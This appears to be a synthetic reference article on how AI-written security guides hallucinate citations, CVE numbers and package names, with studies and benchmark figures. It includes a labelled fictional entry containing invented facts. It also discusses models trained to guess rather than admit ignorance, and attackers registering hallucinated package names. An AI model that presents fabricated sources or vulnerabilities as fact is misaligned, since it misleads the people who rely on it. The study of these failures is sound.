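# Reliability of machine-generated technical reference material on AI security

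## What machine-written AI security references are and why models invent facts

AI security is the protection of AI systems against attack, together with the use of AI in attack and defence. It covers an intruder who tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customer files, and one who uses a chatbot to find a flaw in ordinary software. People in the field often consult reference material to find out which versions of a program have a flaw, how an attack works, or whether anyone has suffered it yet. Language models now write or help write some of this material. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text, its training corpus, to predict which word comes next. These models also produce false statements presented as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucinations do more harm in a reference work than in most other places, because readers looking up a fact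 lack the knowledge they would need to recognise a false answer.

### What practitioners consult

Most lookups begin with a CVE record, a numbered public entry for one software vulnerability in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. For instance, CVE-2021-44228 is the number of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details to many of these records, such as the affected products and a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Log4Shell scored 10. The software's maker usually publishes an advisory that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Researchers may also publish a proof of concept, which is code or input that demonstrates the vulnerability by triggering it.

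MITRE, the non-profit that also operates the CVE programme, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm that AI systems have caused, largely from the press. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The first risk in the 2025 edition is prompt injection, in which text that reaches a model changes its behaviour against the operator's wishes. Misinformation is ninth, so the list already treats false machine-written text as a security vulnerability. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* names hallucination as a major cause and pairs it with overreliance, the habit of trusting a model's output without checking it.

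### Three errors in one entry

The guide entry below is made up for illustration. The paper, its authors, the company and the breach do not exist, and the entry's last sentence is wrong.

> *Indirect prompt injection (fictional entry).* An attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI assistant later reads, and the assistant carries them out. Harrow and Lindqvist first measured the attack in "Latent Instruction Channels in Retrieval Systems" (2024). The attack exposed the payroll records of Veltrane Insurance in March 2025. Setting the model's temperature to zero prevents the attack because the model ignores low-probability instructions.

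The opening sentence is true, which makes the rest easier to believe. The next contains a hallucinated citation, a model's invented reference to a work that does not exist. The Veltrane breach is an invented incident, a reported breach, attack or AI failure that never happened. The advice about temperature rests on a wrong mechanism, a plausible but false technical explanation. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. But the hidden instruction is part of the text from which the model computes those probabilities. If the instruction makes obeying it the most probable continuation, the model will obey every time at a temperature of zero.

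A reader can check the citation fairly well by searching for its title in a scholarly index. Finding nothing is good reason for suspicion, though indexes have gaps, and a reference not found in any index during an audit (an unmatched citation) may still be real. The breach is harder to check because companies keep many breaches quiet, so an empty search for the named insurer and month proves less. If the entry had mentioned only "a European insurer", there would be almost nothing to search for. The temperature claim has no number, title or date to look up. To see that it is wrong, a reader has to understand how models choose words, or run the attack and watch it succeed.

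A lookup also misses misattributed citations, which point to real works that do not say what the text cites them for. The title exists and the link works, so the checker accepts the citation.

Woo (2026), in *Hallucinations at the Firewall*, sets out a plan for testing models on security work and lists the errors to look for: fabricated CVE numbers, wrong severity ratings, fictional malware behaviour, and incoherent attack chains. The plan has no results yet. Woo also observes that organisations bring in AI because they are short of security experts, but need those same experts to check its output.

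### Why true training text still yields false statements

In May 2025, three popular chatbots were asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, then a researcher at OpenAI. Each gave a different wrong title, and one placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005. The correct title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and presents a statistical theory of such errors. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version by the same four researchers, with new experiments, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

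The theory follows the two stages in which developers build a model. Pretraining fits the model to the corpus and produces a base model. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with example answers, human preferences and rewards. Kalai and colleagues prove that an error-free corpus would not be enough to stop a base model from saying false things.

Sort every plausible text into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Suppose the corpus holds valid text only. Now set a test: draw a text, half the time from the corpus and half the time at random from the errors, and decide whether it is valid. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Then, for any base model,

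error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong responses than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the corpus that does.

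The proof considers the two ways of failing the test separately. The model generates an error above the threshold with probability more than 1/|E|, while the test draws it with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. If a valid text falls below the threshold, part of the corpus lies in the region where the model assigns low probability to each text. A calibrated model assigns about the same total probability to that region as the corpus does. The valid texts there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

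We can expect a base model to have a small δ because, if δ were large, scaling the model's high probabilities up or down by a constant would reduce the pretraining loss, and training would normally have found that improvement. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it fits the corpus very poorly. The argument does not depend on the model's internal design or on its producing one word at a time.

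What the theorem leaves open is which texts a model will misjudge. Spelling follows patterns, and models learn patterns. Birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts like these the bound takes a simpler form, which uses the singleton rate s: the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

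where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 in the case of a birthday. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species that appear in the notebook only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not in the notebook at all. Facts that turn up once in a corpus are likewise a gauge of how many facts it lacks, and on those a model that answers can only guess.

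The conditions are strict. Each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen uniformly at random from the candidates, independently of every other question. The corpus contains no errors, though it may contain any number of "I don't know" responses. The questions put to the model come from the same distribution as those in the corpus.

Suppose a corpus held 1,000 statements about security incidents, and 200 of them gave a fact found nowhere else in it. The singleton rate is 0.2, so as a rule of thumb, a calibrated base model that always answers should be wrong about 20% of the time or more. The full formula guarantees nothing for a corpus this small, because at N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, which puts the bound far below zero. With the same share of one-off facts among 100 million statements, the third term falls to about 0.015, and with 364 wrong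 answers per question the bound is about 18%, minus any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate barely over 20% in that case, so the rule of thumb is close to the true minimum. They cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the relationship.

The bound suits incidents better than citations, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Publications usually appear many times, on home pages, in publishers' catalogues and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate ought to be low, yet invented references are a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles poorly, worse than a plain database does. If so, an invented reference is more like a model's trouble counting the letters of a word than its failure to recall a birthday. Wrong explanations of mechanisms are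 probably closer to letter-counting errors too, since many sources explain what temperature does and they mostly agree. Some will come from the training corpus, because base models repeat the errors they learn from. Kalai and colleagues mention this factor but deliberately leave it out of their theory.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and in practice it helps. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, reports that GPT-5, the company's main model of 2025, hallucinates significantly less but still does so. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations largely to the way models are tested. Developers compare models, and choose between versions of their own, by scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one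 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave a little.

Comparing models by accuracy alone can be very misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is better. But if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

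The proposed remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and is worth it. At 70% it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and silence is better. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version puts right.)

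The *Nature* version tests the effect on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy the safeguard looks like a mistake, since it lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated that errors would carry a 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised the same model's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three as well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so refusing every question would have beaten them. These results show that whether a developer has reason to adopt a safeguard depends on the scoring rule. The experiment involved no training, so it did not test whether changing the rule during training would make a model hallucinate less.

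### Objections to the theory

Released models offer indirect evidence on whether training rewards cause fabricated citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base and post-trained versions of the same openly available models on 900 questions, some with well-known sources, some with real but obscure sources, and some with no source to cite. Post-training raised the overall fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%, and asking for citations raised it further in post-trained models. This fits the view that training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, and it was not. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce references on request. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible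 but unproven, and that proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

Others accept that incentives matter but doubt that benchmarks are the most important ones. Wei Xing, writing in The Conversation, argues that users want a confident answer to any question, and that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computing than guessing. A company that fixed its benchmarks would still have to please its users and pay for the computing. This seems right for chatbots for the general public. The argument is weaker for a firm that sells a tool for writing advisories, because its customers lose money when a version number is wrong.

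In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account outright. They argue that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, continues patterns of words and has no contact with the world those words describe. In their view, it must fill gaps in its training data with plausible inventions, and no reward can change that. They conclude that eliminating hallucination requires an outside component that checks each claim against a store of verified facts and blocks any that fail.

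Ackermann and Emanuilov write that a transformer has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer, yet GPT-5-mini withheld 63% of its answers on SimpleQA. They would reply that "I don't know" is another learned string of words, produced without any grasp of when it is warranted. But the confidence signals that researchers extract from models separate right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Kalai and colleagues add that only base models must hallucinate. Their example is a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that hallucination is avoidable, but such a program would have little practical use. Its design is fairly close to what Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend. An outside checker would work well for CVE numbers, because it could compare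 them with an official list, but much less well for explanations of how an attack works, because no such list exists.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) groups other explanations of the cause into theories based on the limits of what programs can compute, theories that treat a model as a lossy compression of its training corpus, and the classification approach of Kalai and colleagues. These explanations may be compatible. For someone relying on an advisory, how far the error rate can fall, and with what trade-offs, matters more than whether it can reach zero.

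*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) raises the objection with the most practical importance: a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds correct answers. Good calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the errors. To abstain well, a model needs discrimination, the ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which researchers score from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% at a score of 0.71 meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at 0.85 and became negligible only from 0.95 upward.

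So better grading would change when a model answers, and with today's signals much of the gain in reliability would come from the model declining to answer. Yona and colleagues propose letting the model answer, but in wording that matches its actual uncertainty. They no longer count an error as a hallucination if it is suitably hedged. That may suit conversation, but it suits reference material badly. The affected-version field in a CVE record has no room for "probably", and someone copying a sentence from a guide into a report can easily drop the hedge.

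Hedging also fails when the model is confidently wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues, against explanations based on calibration, that neither abstention nor better confidence scores will correct a model's mistaken picture of the world. The temperature advice in the fictional entry could easily be an error of this kind.

A last difficulty is the meaning of "fact". The 2025 theory grew out of earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, defines a fact as whatever the distribution of documents contains, true or not. By that definition, a model trained on a corpus that includes a fictitious breach would not hallucinate when it repeats the breach. The newer papers separate valid statements from errors, but they assume an error-free corpus and predict higher error rates when the corpus contains errors. The AI security corpus does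 contain errors, and how many depends partly on how much false text from earlier models is already in circulation.

### Why AI security is exposed

The theory predicts errors where facts are arbitrary and sources are few, which describes much of AI security. A model should recall the CVE number of a well-known vulnerability like Log4Shell as reliably as Einstein's birthday, because Log4Shell appears in thousands of documents. But a flaw in a small machine-learning library may appear only in a CVE record, one advisory, and a few automatic copies of both. The only source for an incident at a single company may be one news story. Events that happen after a model's training ends have no source in its training data, and people in this field tend to ask about the latest events.

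*New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework paper in Harvard's Misinformation Review, suggests that models may be more reliable where knowledge is consolidated. It cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references when the questions concerned scientific topics with broad consensus, but describes this evidence as episodic. Even if this is true, it would not apply to attacks on AI agents, where knowledge is not consolidated.

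A CVE number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number of four or more digits. A model learns this format quickly, but the link between a particular number and a particular flaw is arbitrary, so the model can produce a correctly formatted number that doesn't match the flaw. Even when the year is known, a guess has tens of thousands of ways to be wrong. The CVE programme also issues so many numbers each year that an invented one has a fair chance of belonging to a real record about another product. A quick check then finds a genuine entry, and the reader has to open it to see that it concerns something else, such as a router.

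### What retrieval changes

The usual remedy for invented facts is retrieval. Software turns the question into a search, fetches a handful of passages, and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. OWASP lists retrieval first among its defences against misinformation. Retrieval can supply facts that appeared only once or never in the training data. For example, the model can copy a CVE number from a fetched record instead of inventing one.

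Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that their result on grading also holds for models with search, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards an answer when the search comes back empty or ambiguous. A model also has to search at the right moment and give the results the right weight. Yona and colleagues argue that both depend on a model's ability to gauge its own uncertainty, which current models largely lack, so they search when they do not need to and may fail to search when they should.

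When a model has the right document, its typical error is misreading the source rather than lacking one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* notes that even with perfect retrieval, a model can misinterpret a passage, or fail to resolve a conflict between two passages or between a passage and what it learned in training. Legal research tools that search a database of case law before they answer still hallucinated in 17 to 33% of cases, according to earlier work that Naboulsi cites. The same errors can easily occur with security sources. The National Vulnerability Database and a vendor can assign different CVSS scores to one flaw, so a summary has to pick one or explain the difference. Small changes in wording can also change what an advisory means. For example, an advisory might say that a flaw affects "version 2.4.1 and earlier", and a model that has retrieved it might write "versions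 before 2.4.1". The link and the flaw are both real, but anyone still running 2.4.1 would be wrongly told that they are safe.

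## Controlled tests of invented citations

Invented citations are the easiest of the three errors to count, because a program can look up thousands of titles in an index and list the missing ones. In a large test published in February 2026, models invented about half of the computer science references they gave. Newer models with working search invent far fewer, but their references often have wrong details or point to a real source that does not support the sentence citing it.

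### References on demand

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from 13 developers for references in 40 fields of computer science. In each prompt, they gave a field and a representative paper and requested exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references with authors, title, venue and year. They ran every combination twice, once with online search and step-by-step reasoning on and once with both off. They requested 375,440 references and got 331,809 usable ones.

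Their program checked whether a reference existed by searching for its title in DBLP (an index of computer science papers), then in Google Scholar, then on the open web. It counted the single-character changes needed to turn the title into the closest match, and converted that count into a similarity score between 0 and 1. A reference passed if its best score was above 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. Of the references from published papers, 0.4% failed, compared with 50.3% of those from models. Xu and colleagues then checked 400 passes and 400 failures by hand. The program had classified all the passes and 392 of the failures correctly. The other eight were mostly non-academic sources and papers that the indexes cover badly.

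The program checked only titles, so it accepted citations that paired a real title with made-up authors. It also counted a real paper as invented if the citation badly garbled its title.

Overall, 50.29% of the references failed. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the lowest rate at 14.23%, followed by Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 at 21.25% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.84%. OpenAI's GPT-5 invented 50.92%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.47%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B 94.93%. Across all 13 models, the rate also varied by field, from 28.80% in computational linguistics to 80.19% in digital libraries. It was 59.96% (±4.20 points) in cryptography and security and 57.32% (±4.23) in artificial intelligence, the two fields that AI security draws on most.

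The rate also rose steeply with the date on the reference. Models invented 27.61% of the works they dated to 2000 and 98.75% of those they dated to 2025. This is likely because a model has seen few papers from the last months before its training ended and none from afterwards, and because it may tend to give invented papers recent dates. The test can't separate these two reasons because the models chose the dates themselves.

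Either way, the pattern makes invented citations more likely in AI security. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and most research on attacks against AI agents is more recent still. A reading list on cryptography can draw heavily on classics from the 1970s onward, which models recall well, but a list on prompt injection has to come almost entirely from the years for which models invented the most citations. The 60% rate for cryptography and security therefore probably understates how often these 13 models would have invented citations on AI security. The worst years should move forward as developers train on newer text, so a model trained in 2026 should cite papers from 2023 much more reliably, though it will still be weak on the latest attacks.

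Real papers also recurred far more often than invented ones when the researchers repeated a prompt. They scored recurrence from 0 (no title recurs) towards 1 (the same titles keep recurring). GPT-5's real references scored 0.51 and its invented ones scored 0.04. Asking twice and keeping only the titles that recur should therefore remove most invented papers, but it would also remove many real ones.

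### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The prompt told the models to give the full number of references, never return an empty list and not apologise. A model that could recall only six suitable papers could comply only by inventing four more. More natural requests may produce fewer inventions. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, used prompts such as "survey key works in X" in a pilot with about 200 citations. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick invented about 21% of its references in the pilot, compared with 45.84% in GhostCite. The comparison is rough. The pilot had only about 50 citations per model, so the 21% could easily be off by 11 points in either direction, and it labelled partly correct references separately. Even so, the gap suggests that the way people ask has a large effect.

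Switching on search and reasoning left the average rate about the same (54.78%, against 52.65% without), and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.54% to 58.97%. But Xu and colleagues reached all 13 models through a third-party service, and they warn that its search setting may not have activated the developers' full search tools. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about chatbots whose search works. The models are also old by now, released between December 2024 and September 2025.

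### Newer models without search

Later models are better at citing research papers from memory, but not well enough to rely on. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between 2023 and 2026 to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was not in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The task may have been unusually hard, because the removed reference in 50 of the passages was itself a published fabrication, and there may be no real paper that fits.

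The models in this test could decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses, which helped give it the lowest fabrication rate of any model, 10.2%. When it did answer, 21.3% of its responses were fabricated. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0% of its responses. A low fabrication rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model knew more papers or answered fewer questions.

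Topaz and colleagues also checked the citation details. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the full author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the model had made up the rest. A test that checked only titles would have scored Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost equally, because they found real papers in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but every detail was right in 54.6% of Opus 4.6's responses and 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's.

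For *Citing Less Critically* (2026), researchers had six models fill 63,944 gaps in text with citations and matched the results against a scholarly database. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 search the web for 100 unmatched references from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the older, smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of the GPT-5.1 references, 28% were invented, 51% were real works under a wrong title, and 21% were correct but missed by the database match. Of the Claude 3.5 Haiku references, 73% were invented and 24% were real works under a wrong title.

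Wrong titles were about equally common for both models, although these percentages make them look as if they had become more common. The percentages are shares of unmatched references, which made up about 30% of GPT-5.1's total and 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Of all its references, GPT-5.1, the stronger model, invented roughly 8% and gave a wrong title for 15%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku invented 44% and gave a wrong title for about 15%. Two models from different companies are not enough to establish a trend, and samples of 100 are small, but a change in the mix of errors need not mean that any kind of error has become more frequent.

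The strongest models of late 2026 have almost stopped inventing at least one kind of source, sections of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put questions from Thai court cases to 33 models and checked the sections they cited against a full collection of Thai statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Weak open models still did badly, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

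Models are less likely to invent statutes than papers, however, because a legal code numbers its sections in sequence, and a wrong guess within a known code will usually land on a section that exists. The same test scored the overlap between the sections a model cited and those the court relied on, where 1 is a perfect match. The large developers' commercial models, answering from memory, scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Some of the extra sections they cited were relevant law that the court had not needed, but a model can cite only real sections and still miss the ones that decide the case.

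### What working search fixes

When a model is given real papers to cite, it rarely invents others. In an experiment for *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten papers to cite from a list of 30. No model averaged more than 1.2% of citations outside the list. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.09%, and several models cited only papers on the list.

Ordinary code can catch the few invented citations that remain. Aaron Tay, head of data services at the Singapore Management University library, describes how academic search tools can do this. The software labels each retrieved paper, and the model cites papers by label in its answer. A script then checks every label against the list of retrieved papers, sends the answer back if one does not match, and builds each reference from the index record instead of having the model write it.

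Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. An automatic checker matched 93 confidently, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious. Tay looked up the seven and found that all were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or a word dropped from the title. He calls the test small and informal, and finding no invented references among 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The checker will also accept a fake paper if one gets into the index it relies on.

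Research agents search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that two agents built on models from 2025 or earlier had invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for simpler models with search.

Search helps less with the details of a reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference entry for each. All three models used their developers' search tools. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Most of the errors were omissions, and the models invented 1.8% of the fields.

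Accuracy was again lower for recent work, at 65.0% of fields for papers from 2025 and 2026, compared with 92.7% for highly cited papers. Among AI papers, GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for those from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Gemini 3 Flash was much more accurate, at 83.4% for recent papers across all disciplines, so part of the problem is how well a product's search works. A second step, in which software fetched the official record and the model corrected its entry against it, raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%.

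### Whether the source supports the claim

A misattributed citation passes every test described so far. To find one, somebody has to open the source and compare it with the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated this for reports that 14 models wrote with web search. Their software fetched each cited page, and a model judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the specific claim. Some of the results were:

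| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Letting the models search more lowered their support scores. As the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

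The last column probably overstates the problem. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if its verdict was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to support. The judge was itself a model, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The share of claims that the sources contradict must be smaller than the share that failed, but the test does not give that figure.

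Some unsupported sentences are faithful to a source that the agent read but did not cite. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through three open-source research systems, each made up of several model-driven agents. Some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were statements that the orchestrator's material did not support. In the rest, the statement had support, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material had reached the orchestrator without a citation. The method's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of sentences, so it is approximate.

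Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, while the AI-Q component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. This fits the finding that more searching hurts, because a model with more sources to combine has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one.

Numbers are misattributed in the same way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that roughly four in five unsupported numbers in research papers written by AI agents existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A security guide with this kind of error might give the success rate of an attack on one model as the rate for another. Because the number would appear in the cited paper, a reader would have to find the right row of the right table to notice the error.

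There is good evidence that nonexistent sources make up a shrinking share of citation errors. There is much less evidence that misattribution has become more common, because nobody has used the same method to measure whether cited sources support the claims across several years of models. In Onweller and colleagues' comparison, later versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5 scored lower than earlier ones, but Claude Sonnet's score rose from 51.8% to 58.7% between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

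### What the rates can show about a guide written today

Readers of an AI security guide seldom know which model helped write it, whether that model had search, or whether anyone checked the result. Depending on these factors, the expected share of invented references ranges from almost none to more than half. In a guide with 40 references, about 24 would not exist at the 60% rate that GhostCite found for cryptography and security. At a 1% rate, the chance of at least one invented reference would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, if the errors are independent.

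An invented reference is therefore stronger evidence that a guide is unreliable than it was in 2024. Search and a simple script now prevent nearly all invented references, so finding one suggests that the writer used a weak model or one without search, and that nobody checked the list. The guide's other claims then deserve less trust too. Finding that every reference exists is weaker evidence that the guide is reliable, because models that almost always gave working links still failed the support test on a quarter to three fifths of their claims.

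None of these tests used guides to AI security, and the figures on support come from models from early 2026 or earlier. The tests cannot give the error rate of a particular guide, but they do suggest that a reader with limited time should check specific claims about recent attacks, especially numbers, in long reports that draw on many sources.

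## Controlled tests of invented vulnerabilities, software packages and web addresses

A reader who looks up an invented citation loses a few minutes. Invented CVE numbers, software packages and web addresses can do more damage because readers act on them, by patching a program, installing a tool or logging in to a site. In coding tasks without search, five models in wide use in early 2026 invented about 4 to 5% of the packages they named, no better than the best model of 2024. An attacker can register an invented package name and wait for people to install the package. Attackers have taken over a few invented names, but there is little evidence so far of victims.

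### Real and fabricated CVE numbers

In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could tell real CVE numbers from fake ones. They took 100 real numbers at random from GitHub's advisory database. They used a script to generate 100 fake ones in the same format, discarding any that the National Vulnerability Database listed. They asked ChatGPT to write an advisory for each number, giving the product, severity, date and description. They also asked it to identify the fake numbers and to match advisories to their CVE numbers.

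| What ChatGPT received (100 of each) | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real CVE numbers | Write an advisory | 96 plausible |
| Fabricated CVE numbers | Write an advisory | 97 plausible |
| Fabricated CVE numbers | Say whether the number is real | 0 flagged as fake |
| GitHub's advisories for the real numbers | Give the CVE number | 94 right, 6 wrong |
| Its own advisories for the real numbers | Give the CVE number | 1 matched the original |
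| Its own advisories for the fabricated numbers | Give a CVE number | 10 belonged to real records, 90 did not exist |

A single rater judged an advisory plausible if a reader might believe it, regardless of its accuracy. Of the 100 advisories ChatGPT wrote for real vulnerability numbers, 95 had nothing in common with the actual flaw, and none came close to the original advisory. ChatGPT made up advisories for real and fabricated numbers alike, and they looked equally convincing.

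The 6% of numbers that were wrong came from tests with GitHub's genuine advisories, though the paper's abstract could be read as saying they came from tests with ChatGPT's own. With its own advisories, ChatGPT returned the original number once in 100 tries, which is unsurprising because nearly all of those advisories described some other flaw.

The 94 correct numbers are harder to explain. A description gives clues to the number by naming a product, its versions and the type of flaw, whereas the number shows only a year. Even so, it is odd that a model could give the correct numbers for 94 flaws but describe hardly any of them, and Abdullah and colleagues do not explain why.

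The prompt for advisories told ChatGPT to fill in the labelled fields and write nothing else, so it did not allow a warning. The direct question about fabricated numbers allowed one, but ChatGPT still flagged none of them. However, Abdullah and colleagues report no matching question about real numbers, so ChatGPT may have been calling every number real.

The tests ran between April and June 2024, and the paper identifies the model only as ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time when Topaz and colleagues asked it for references, so the result of 0 flags in 100 is probably out of date for the most cautious models. A model with search can also look up a vulnerability's number, but finding it in the official records no longer proves that the vulnerability is real, because fabricated ones have entered those records, according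 to The Next Web.

Models rarely cite wrong CVE numbers when they are given the right record. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested models on writing rules that detect network attacks. When the models worked from CVE records, a negligible share of the rules cited an unrelated CVE or an IP address not in the source material. That share rose quickly when the researchers added proof-of-concept code to the prompt.

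### Package names in generated code

A package is reusable code published under a name. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry, PyPI, and JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from another, npm. One short command downloads and installs a package, and technical guides often print such commands for readers to copy. Neither registry reviews a first upload, so anyone with an email address can publish under an unused name.

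The largest measurement of invented packages is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the code and asked each model which packages its code needed. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

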